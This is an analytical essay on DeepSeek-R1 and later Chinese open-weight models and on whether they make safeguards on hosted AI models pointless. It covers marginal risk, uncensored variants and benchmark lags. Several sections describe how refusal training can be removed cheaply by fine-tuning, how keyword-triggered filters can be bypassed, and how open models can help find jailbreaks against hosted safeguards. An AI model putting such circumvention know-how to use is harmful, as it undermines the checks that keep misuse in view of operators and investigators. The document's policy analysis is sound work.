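# DeepSeek-R1, later Chinese open-weight models, and whether they make safeguards on hosted AI models pointless

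## What are open-weight and hosted models, and how is their misuse restrained?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 for anyone to download, run and change. Other Chinese companies publish models in the same way, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family, and Z.AI, which makes GLM. The leading American developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on servers they control and take various measures to stop people from using them for fraud, hacking or weapons. But a person whom ChatGPT turns away can now download a capable model instead. Whether the measures still achieve much depends first on what they are and where they sit. Some are part of the model, but most belong to the service around it and no longer apply when the model is run elsewhere.

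### Weights and reasoning models

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field by 96 experts, distinguishes this from "open source", which also requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model. R1 has such a licence, but experts disagree on whether a developer must also publish the training data and code for a model to count as open source.

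A hosted model is one that people use through a service its operator controls, either a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. A model can be both open-weight and hosted, as R1 is, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and also hosts it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are Western hosted models, meaning that a US or European developer serves them and keeps the weights private.

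R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the company produced this behaviour. DeepSeek first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check, without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model generated 16 attempts at each problem. The training procedure scored each attempt, mainly on whether the final answer was right, and adjusted the weights to make attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. During training, the attempts grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further rounds of training for readability, helpfulness and safety produced R1, which roughly matched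 OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, in mathematics.

DeepSeek warns in the same paper that better reasoning makes misuse more dangerous, because a person who gets past R1's safeguards will get a more workable plan for making explosives, for example, than a weaker model would give.

R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive but far exceeds the memory of any home graphics card. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models to imitate R1. Someone who runs "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop is almost certainly running one of these smaller models.

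### What publication allows and rules out

Once the weights are public, anyone with the right hardware can copy the model, alter it and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Many of the benefits of open weights come from this freedom. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt the model to their needs.

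A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the power to recall the model or force anyone to update it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

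A site like Hugging Face can still take a model down. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, this is likely to deter many casual misusers but not determined ones, because existing copies keep circulating. Copies are easy to share, since the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fits on a USB stick.

### The layers around a hosted model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For R1, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a second model to tell the two apart, and used that model's scores as part of the reward when training R1. The tendency to refuse is stored in R1's weights.

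Users can often get around refusal training with a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Operators of hosted models therefore add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful.

The operator can also watch accounts over time, and a month of requests from one account may reveal a purpose that no single request does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) provide for monitoring and state that people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. A banned user can open a new account, but identity checks make that harder. Anthropic may ask for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie before it grants certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks, according to Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI has required identity documents since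 April 2025 from developers who want its advanced models through the API, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* in June 2026.

The last layer is reporting misuse to the police or the public, which an operator can do only if it can see what its users are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and then uncovered and publicly reported a much larger operation. It included a website of copied academic work and efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces new detection tools and support for police investigators.

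### What survives when the weights are public

Very few of these safeguards remain once a developer releases a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. The framework has some credibility on this because Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of how people use the model all depend on users reaching the model through the developer. A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off, as Casper and colleagues point out.

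Tse and colleagues discuss one partial exception elsewhere in the same framework. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, and it is hard to train that knowledge into the model afterwards. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by giving the model a textbook. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that developers reported selecting training data for safety in six of them. R1 was not one of them, though DeepSeek may have done such work without writing about it.

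That leaves refusal training, which a person who holds the weights can undo. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so further training or direct edits can remove it. Tse and colleagues report that training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough. The model still has the knowledge afterwards that its refusals held back. Researchers have had little success so far in building refusals that resist such tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training by outsiders, and even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

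Tse and colleagues note that the biggest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of this risk. But only one such group needs to retrain a model, because it can then publish the result for others to use.

### Uncensored variants

Many people already publish uncensored variants, which are copies of open-weight models with the tendency to refuse requests removed.

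10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. The copies sit under many different accounts, so taking down an original does not remove its copies.

About 38% of the uncensored models and copies derive from Chinese models. Their share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of them derive from Qwen, not DeepSeek, which 10a Labs attributes to how widely Qwen is used rather than to any preference for Chinese models. Many of the uncensored models are small. 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, around a hundredth of R1's size. The large number of uncensored variants therefore doesn't mean that many are near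 the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence.

Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models as one of the main remaining places to control access. An earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models on one such site, Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaching its content policy, by putting a label on the model's page.

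### Three ways to reach the same model

People can use R1 through DeepSeek's website, app or API, through another company that runs the weights on its servers, or by self-hosting, which means running the downloaded weights on hardware they control. The safeguards differ a good deal between these routes.

| Safeguard | DeepSeek's own service | Another company's servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
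| Refusal training | Present | Present, unless the company serves an altered copy | Present until someone removes it |
| Classifiers | DeepSeek's risk control system | Only if the company adds them | Only if the user adds them |
| Monitoring, bans, identity checks, reports | Possible for DeepSeek | Possible for the company | None by the developer |

DeepSeek has described the risk control system on its official service. After each exchange, software compares the user's request with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven safety standards that cover subjects including weapons, cybercrime and compliance with local law. DeepSeek-V3 assesses the answer against these standards, and the system uses the result to decide whether to retract the answer. By this description, a harmful request that contains none of the keywords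 is never sent to DeepSeek-V3 for assessment.

The company tested R1 with and without the system on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them. With the system, that fell to 8.5%, while the share of requests that R1 or the system rejected rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. So the file that people download lacks a good part of the protection on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek recommends but does not require that other companies offering R1 build a similar system. Some companies instead sell access to uncensored models. 10a Labs describes one such service, which includes an altered version of Z.AI's GLM and requires no hardware or technical skill from its customers.

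"The attacker used DeepSeek" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to DeepSeek's hosted service or to a self-hosted copy of the model. Often it means the hosted service, where the company could in principle have blocked the requests, closed the account or kept records for investigators. The attacker could have done the same thing if DeepSeek had never published any weights. Such a case is evidence of weak safeguards on a hosted service, but it is little evidence about self-hosting unless investigators established which route the attacker took.

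### Marginal risk

Open weights can add to the danger only where people could not have done the same harm just as easily by other means. This added danger is usually called marginal risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the risk that a general-purpose AI model or system adds compared with a relevant baseline, such as a comparable risk from existing non-AI technology. For open release, the baseline is existing alternatives, including closed models.

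The marginal risk can differ greatly from one harm to another. The report cites early research in which people with only internet access found information related to biological weapons about as often as people who also had a 2023 chatbot, which suggests those chatbots added little risk. It also cites several studies that found a significant increase in sexual abuse imagery after the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

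The choice of baseline needs care because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each release in a series can add very little risk compared with the one before, while the total increase is large. The report calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the concept and repeats the warning that small increases can accumulate.

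## What does the substitution argument claim, and what does it predict?

The substitution argument applies marginal-risk reasoning to safeguards. It holds that making hosted models harder to misuse prevents little harm, because a person whom ChatGPT or Claude refuses can get similar help from an open-weight model. The argument has four premises:

1. An open-weight model is good enough for the harm in question.
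2. Its safeguards are weak, or users can remove them.
3. Misusers know this and can switch to it cheaply.
4. Such models stay available.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are true for the same harm. A model that writes good phishing emails may be no use for making a pathogen, so the argument can hold for fraud but not for biological weapons.

Premise 2 is the easiest to grant, since anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training. Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that copies of models that are already public will stay in circulation, which is correct. The second is that companies will keep publishing models close to the frontier. The argument depends on this because hosted models keep improving, but companies could stop.

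Premise 3 is harder to judge because it is about people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and it treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. A misuser can avoid that work by downloading an uncensored variant. But *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects blog post from April 2026, says a strong model also needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools it knows how to use, and the computing power to run it. A misuser can rent the computing power from a company that hosts open models, but that company may be able to monitor the requests.

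In its strong form, the substitution argument is that hosted safeguards prevent no harm, because everyone they stop goes on to do equal damage with an open model. If that is true, a developer could drop its safeguards without making anyone less safe. In its weak form, the argument is that safeguards prevent less harm than they did before good open models existed. If only the weak form is true, the developer has to weigh the harm its safeguards still prevent against their drawbacks, including mistaken refusals of legitimate users.

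### Marginal risk turned round

Researchers first used marginal risk to judge open releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most did not clearly assess how much open models add to the risk.

They also proposed a better procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk and then the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

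The substitution argument applies this method in reverse. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open release adds to a background that includes hosted models. The substitution argument is about how much risk a hosted model's safeguards remove when open models are already available. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, which is different from finding that the risk was low. Similarly, a lack of evidence that safeguards prevent harm does not prove that they prevent none.

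Companies that run hosted models have written a version of the substitution argument into their own safety policies. In its March 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

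That version of the policy used two baselines. Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023 to judge whether it could seriously help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It judged the safeguards good enough only if testing showed that attackers were highly unlikely to get help far beyond what "other available tools" would give them. The first baseline is fixed, but the second rises as other tools improve, so a strong open release makes the safeguards test easier to pass even if the safeguards haven't changed.

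Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more checks on this reasoning in version 3.4, which took effect in July. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model accounts for only a small share of the total risk. It plans to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first generation, whatever its competitors do.

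OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. OpenAI reasons that if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, this could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, but only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet when the other developer has published its weights. The first is much harder, because OpenAI would have to establish something close to the strong form of the substitution argument.

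### Who makes the argument

In the weeks after R1 came out, prominent people made claims that were similar to the substitution argument but not the same. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, posted that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Like the substitution argument, this implies that restraint on one side achieves little if the other side shows none. But Sacks was talking about competition between companies, and Fortune (2025) disputed the claim that China had imposed no such restrictions. The Internet Governance Project (2025) points out that the order had told the Department of Commerce to apply marginal-risk analysis to open models, so rescinding it also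 cancelled the government's instruction to study the question.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used wording closer to the strong form. A week after the release, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 397* that "all these forms of control have become moot", meaning control over how reasoning ability spreads. DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1 had shown that 800,000 samples, made with the help of a strong reasoning model, are enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. Before R1, a company could keep such samples scarce by hiding its model's chain of thought, as OpenAI did. Afterwards anyone could generate them. This supports premise 1, since it makes capable open models easier to produce, but it does not directly show whether refusing harmful requests still works. Later in 2025 Clark called the excitement about DeepSeek "perhaps a bit overblown" and put its model six to eight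 months behind the American laboratories, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*.

In April 2026, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a different argument against hosted safeguards. After Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, Delangue (2026) responded on X that APIs and limited releases "are not a safety policy, they're a business model", and that they give a false impression of control, especially in cybersecurity. If, as he implies, people can get around access restrictions, a misuser doesn't need to switch to an open model, because they can use the hosted one. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company distributes open models.

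Three months later, guardrails (another word for safeguards) caused problems for Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the guardrails of American models hampered the company's defenders during an autonomous cyberattack, so it turned to a Chinese model instead. Refusals did lead to a switch in this case, but the user was a legitimate company whose business is open models, so the case provides little evidence of how readily an ordinary fraudster would switch. It does show that hosted safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers.

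Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, states the argument most fully. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak. The controls covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because complying was too complex, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Two weeks later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments were focused on the wrong problem. He wrote that open models had become good enough for "straightforward, workaday hacking", that their guardrails were ineffective and easy to remove, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos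 on a desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing government and company systems than into mandating guardrails or banning exports.

Uren narrows the claim by granting that nobody can simply ask an open model to run a fully automated hacking campaign, and that the people open models help are expert users. But his main example is an unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude and GPT models. Uren asserts that this hacker could now easily do the same with Qwen 3.6, but he cites no test of that, and a weaker model might not be enough for someone with so little skill.

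Uren also warns against overemphasising guardrails, because the hosted models barely hindered the hacker. He thinks a model cannot distinguish criminal hacking from authorised security testing without information about the user's intent. This is a serious objection to hosted safeguards, but it would be just as serious if there were no open-weight models.

### How much harm the safeguards prevent

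A simple formula helps to separate these claims. Suppose that N people would misuse a hosted model if nothing stopped them, and that each would then cause an expected harm h. Safeguards stop a share s of them. Of those whom the safeguards stop, a share r switch to an open model and cause harm o, while the rest carry on without AI and cause harm b. The harm prevented is the total without safeguards minus the total with them:

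Harm prevented = N · s · [h − r·o − (1 − r)·b]

The following example uses invented numbers: N = 1,000, s = 0.5, h = 10, r = 0.6 and b = 4. The unit of harm could be a thousand dollars stolen. In the first case, the open model is no better than having no AI, so o is also 4. Without safeguards, the 1,000 people cause 10,000 units of harm. With safeguards, the 500 who get through cause 5,000 and the 500 who are stopped cause 2,000, so the safeguards prevent 3,000.

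Now suppose a better open model comes out and o rises to 7. The 300 people who switch cause 2,100 units of harm instead of 1,200, and the harm prevented falls from 3,000 to 2,100. The safeguards have lost 30% of their value, and a partial loss like this is what the weak form of the argument predicts.

The table shows the harm prevented for other values of r and o, with everything else the same.

| Share who switch (r) | Open model no better than no AI (o = 4) | Useful open model (o = 7) | Open model as good as the hosted one (o = 10) |
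|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |

As long as the open model is no more useful to misusers than the hosted one, and working without AI is less harmful than using either, the result reaches zero only if everyone switches (r = 1) and the open model is just as good (o = h). The safeguards still prevent 1,200 units of harm if the open model is as good but four in ten people give up on AI, and 1,500 if everyone switches to a somewhat weaker model.

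Open models remove a fraction r(o − b)/(h − b) of the safeguards' value. The strong form of the argument is that this fraction is 1, and the weak form is only that it is above 0, which is true as soon as anybody switches to an open model that is better than nothing. Most of the real disagreement is therefore about the size of the fraction, which will differ from one kind of harm to another. The fraction doesn't depend on N or s, so data on how many people a safeguard stops can't settle its size without data on what those people do next.

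The formula also shows that safeguards can fail for reasons unrelated to open models. Delangue's leaking barriers and Uren's point about intent both amount to a low s. Another objection is that b is already close to h. *AI safety is not a model property*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes this objection about biological weapons. It argues that the information is readily available online and that the hard part is the physical work of obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the agent. If so, the model's refusal prevents little harm even when the user has no other model to use.

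#### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all misusers alike, but some are more persistent than others. Someone who asks an idle question and gives up after one refusal is unlikely to look for an uncensored model, and even simple refusal training stops that person. More robust safeguards mainly stop additional people who would have kept trying, and those people are also more likely to switch. So r may be much higher among the people a new classifier stops than among everyone the safeguards stop, and the substitution argument may be stronger against extra robustness than against having safeguards at all.

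The value of o could also be larger than h. The operator of a hosted model may notice a misuser after a few weeks and close the account, but nobody monitors a self-hosted copy. A refusal would then push the misuser to a model with which they can do more harm. With the invented numbers, o would have to reach 14 before the safeguards did more harm than good.

Open models can also affect s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Attackers can search on their own hardware, where the hosted model's provider can't monitor them, and then use what they find to get past the hosted model's safeguards. This makes hosted safeguards less effective even if no one switches to an open model.

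Safeguards that only delay a harm can still be worth having. When a hosted model gains a new dangerous ability, no open model has it yet, so for that ability o equals b and the safeguards keep their full value until an open model catches up. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and argues that this gives time to warn people about the threat of AI takeover and prepare for it. The same reasoning applies to misuse, as long as somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

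Finally, the formula takes the open models as given, which can mislead when both sides reason the same way. Tse and colleagues write in their framework for open releases that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A company could use this to justify publishing its weights by arguing that hosted models are easy to misuse. The operator of a hosted model could then justify weak safeguards by arguing that the weights are public.

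Suppose r = 1 and o = 10 in the example. Hosted safeguards prevent nothing if the open model is public, and keeping the open model private prevents nothing if the hosted model has no safeguards. Doing both prevents 3,000 units of harm. Each company can correctly conclude that its own restraint is useless, although restraint by both would work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave a related reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, which was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

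### Three predictions

The first prediction of the substitution argument is that **people whom a hosted model refuses finish the job elsewhere**. Investigators who follow a banned fraudster should find the same fraud continuing at roughly the same scale with the help of an open model. Evidence that the fraudster downloaded Qwen would support a high r but leave o unknown, because the fraudster might then have failed or taken much longer. The strong form of the argument requires people both to switch and to do just as well afterwards.

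The second prediction is that **misuse moves towards open models**. Their share of AI-assisted crime should rise when a much better one comes out, as happened in January 2025, and it should rise most for the harms that hosted models guard against best. Some misusers will go straight to an open model because they expect a refusal, so they will never appear in a hosted model's records. (In the formula, they count among the people whom the safeguards stop.)

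A rising share of misuse is not enough by itself to indicate substitution. Chinese open models have also become popular with legitimate users, and criminals may adopt them for the same reasons, such as price. Misuse would have to shift to these models further or faster than ordinary use. It also matters whether a criminal ran the weights or used the developer's website.

Image generation is an example of such a concentration. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They are small enough to run at home and good enough for the purpose, so premises 1 and 3 are much easier to satisfy than they are for hacking with a model the size of R1.

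The third prediction is that **misusers put less effort into getting into hosted models**. Jailbreaks take time to develop, and stolen accounts and false identities cost money. Misusers have reason to spend that time and money only if the hosted model is worth more to them than the open model that anyone can download. If open models have caught up, demand for illicit access to Claude or ChatGPT should mostly disappear. If criminals keep paying for access, that suggests they still find hosted models more useful.

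This evidence is useful because it shows how misusers spend their own money and time, but it has other possible explanations. A stolen account also supplies free computing power, and some people develop jailbreaks for research or for fun.

### Why weak safeguards would hide the effect

All three predictions depend on hosted safeguards stopping a fair number of people. If s is low, none of the effects will show up clearly, even if the premises are true.

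In the example with s = 0.5, the safeguards stop 500 people and 300 of them switch to open models. Open models then account for 300 of the 800 people who misuse AI, or 37.5%. If s is 0.02 and everything else stays the same, the safeguards stop 20 people and 12 of them switch, while 980 carry on with the hosted model. Open models then account for only about 1.2% of the misusers. Someone looking at crime reports would see almost nothing but hosted models and might conclude that misusers don't switch, although the share of stopped people who switched is 60% in both cases.

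There would also be few people with refused requests to follow, which makes the first prediction hard to test. And if rewording a request gets past a refusal, as it did for Uren's hacker, misusers already put in so little effort that it could hardly decline.

Continued misuse of hosted models could therefore have two explanations. Open models may be a poor substitute, in which case stronger safeguards would prevent a good deal of harm. Or hosted safeguards may be so easy to get past that nobody has needed a substitute yet, in which case stronger ones might just drive people to open models. With the invented numbers and o = 7, safeguards that stop 2% of misusers prevent 84 units of harm, and raising s to 0.5 would prevent another 2,016. With r = 1 and o = 10, raising s would prevent nothing. While s is low, the crime reports could look almost the same in both cases.

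Sudden changes in s are the most informative, for example when an operator adds a new classifier or bans a whole group of accounts. If researchers can follow the people affected, they can see how many switch to an open model, how many find another way into a hosted one, and how many give up.

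## How close to the frontier did the Chinese open-weight models come?

The first premise of the substitution argument is that an open-weight model is good enough to enable the harm in question. One way to start checking this is to measure how far the best open models trail the best hosted ones. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers disagree about which tests to use.

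### The releases

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs. Other Chinese companies quickly followed, according to a timeline in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026). In April 2025, Alibaba released the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 235 billion parameters, and in July the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with about a trillion.

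Moonshot published an improved version, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1.

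The licences vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM-5 as free of restrictions on use, but not Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2 from November 2025. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro under its own licence, according to the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. These terms matter to a company that wants to sell access to a model, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore them.

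### What R1 showed about training a model to reason

OpenAI had already shown with o1 that a model can solve harder problems by reasoning at length, but it kept its training method secret. R1-Zero, the precursor to R1, showed that a model can learn to do this when training rewards little more than correct final answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning during training. "Wait" was rare at first and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps.

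DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, but not many worked solutions written by people. It estimates that turning its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, which any company with a good base model could afford.

The method depends on a base model that was expensive to train, though. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a great deal of mathematics and code. The company acknowledges that some web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The method also works best where a program can check the answer. When DeepSeek instead used another model to score R1's helpfulness, training eventually raised those scores while R1's performance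 on programming problems fell.

DeepSeek compared the finished R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
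| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 measures, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The two models were about equal in mathematics, but o1 was clearly better at recalling facts and editing code. DeepSeek also admitted that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. Someone who wanted a model to operate hacking software would therefore have found R1 less useful than its mathematics scores suggest.

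### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and finds how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64.

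OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1's release. DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, which was only 34 days old when R1 appeared. If R1 matched that version, the lag was about one month instead of four.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. After an open model is released, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Release-day figures therefore show open models at their closest to the frontier, and a misuser on an ordinary day faces a larger gap.

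The choice of index can matter more than either of these. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on a common scale. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares models only on benchmarks from their own era, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The two approaches can disagree by months. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier, counting it as a match for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis instead counts DeepSeek V3, which came out that December, as the open model that matched GPT-4o.

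### The US government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested DeepSeek's models twice. In September 2025 it compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

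The second evaluation, CAISI (2026), appeared in May and covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. It put V4 about eight months behind the frontier.

#### How CAISI pooled the benchmarks

An average of raw scores would be misleading, because 80% on an easy benchmark means less than 40% on a hard one. CAISI instead borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

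p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full record of which models solved which tasks. Solving a task that most models fail raises a model's estimated ability more than solving one that nearly every model can do.

CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

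CAISI estimated the gap in months by plotting the ability of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a trend line to each group. The American line reached a given ability roughly eight months before the Chinese line. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

#### Disputes over the benchmarks

DeepSeek's own results for V4 put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so its worse result was not caused by running the model badly. The two disagree because they chose different tests, as these CAISI results show.

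| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 did well on the first three benchmarks, which are public. It fell far behind on the last two, whose tasks are not public, and on CAISI's cyber benchmark.

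The eight-month figure warrants caution. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning benchmark reported for V4, so it counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. Outsiders can't check results on unpublished tests. CAISI also works for a government with an interest in the result, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates".

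But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. The mathematics tests are also a poor measure of the gap, because all the models score above 90%.

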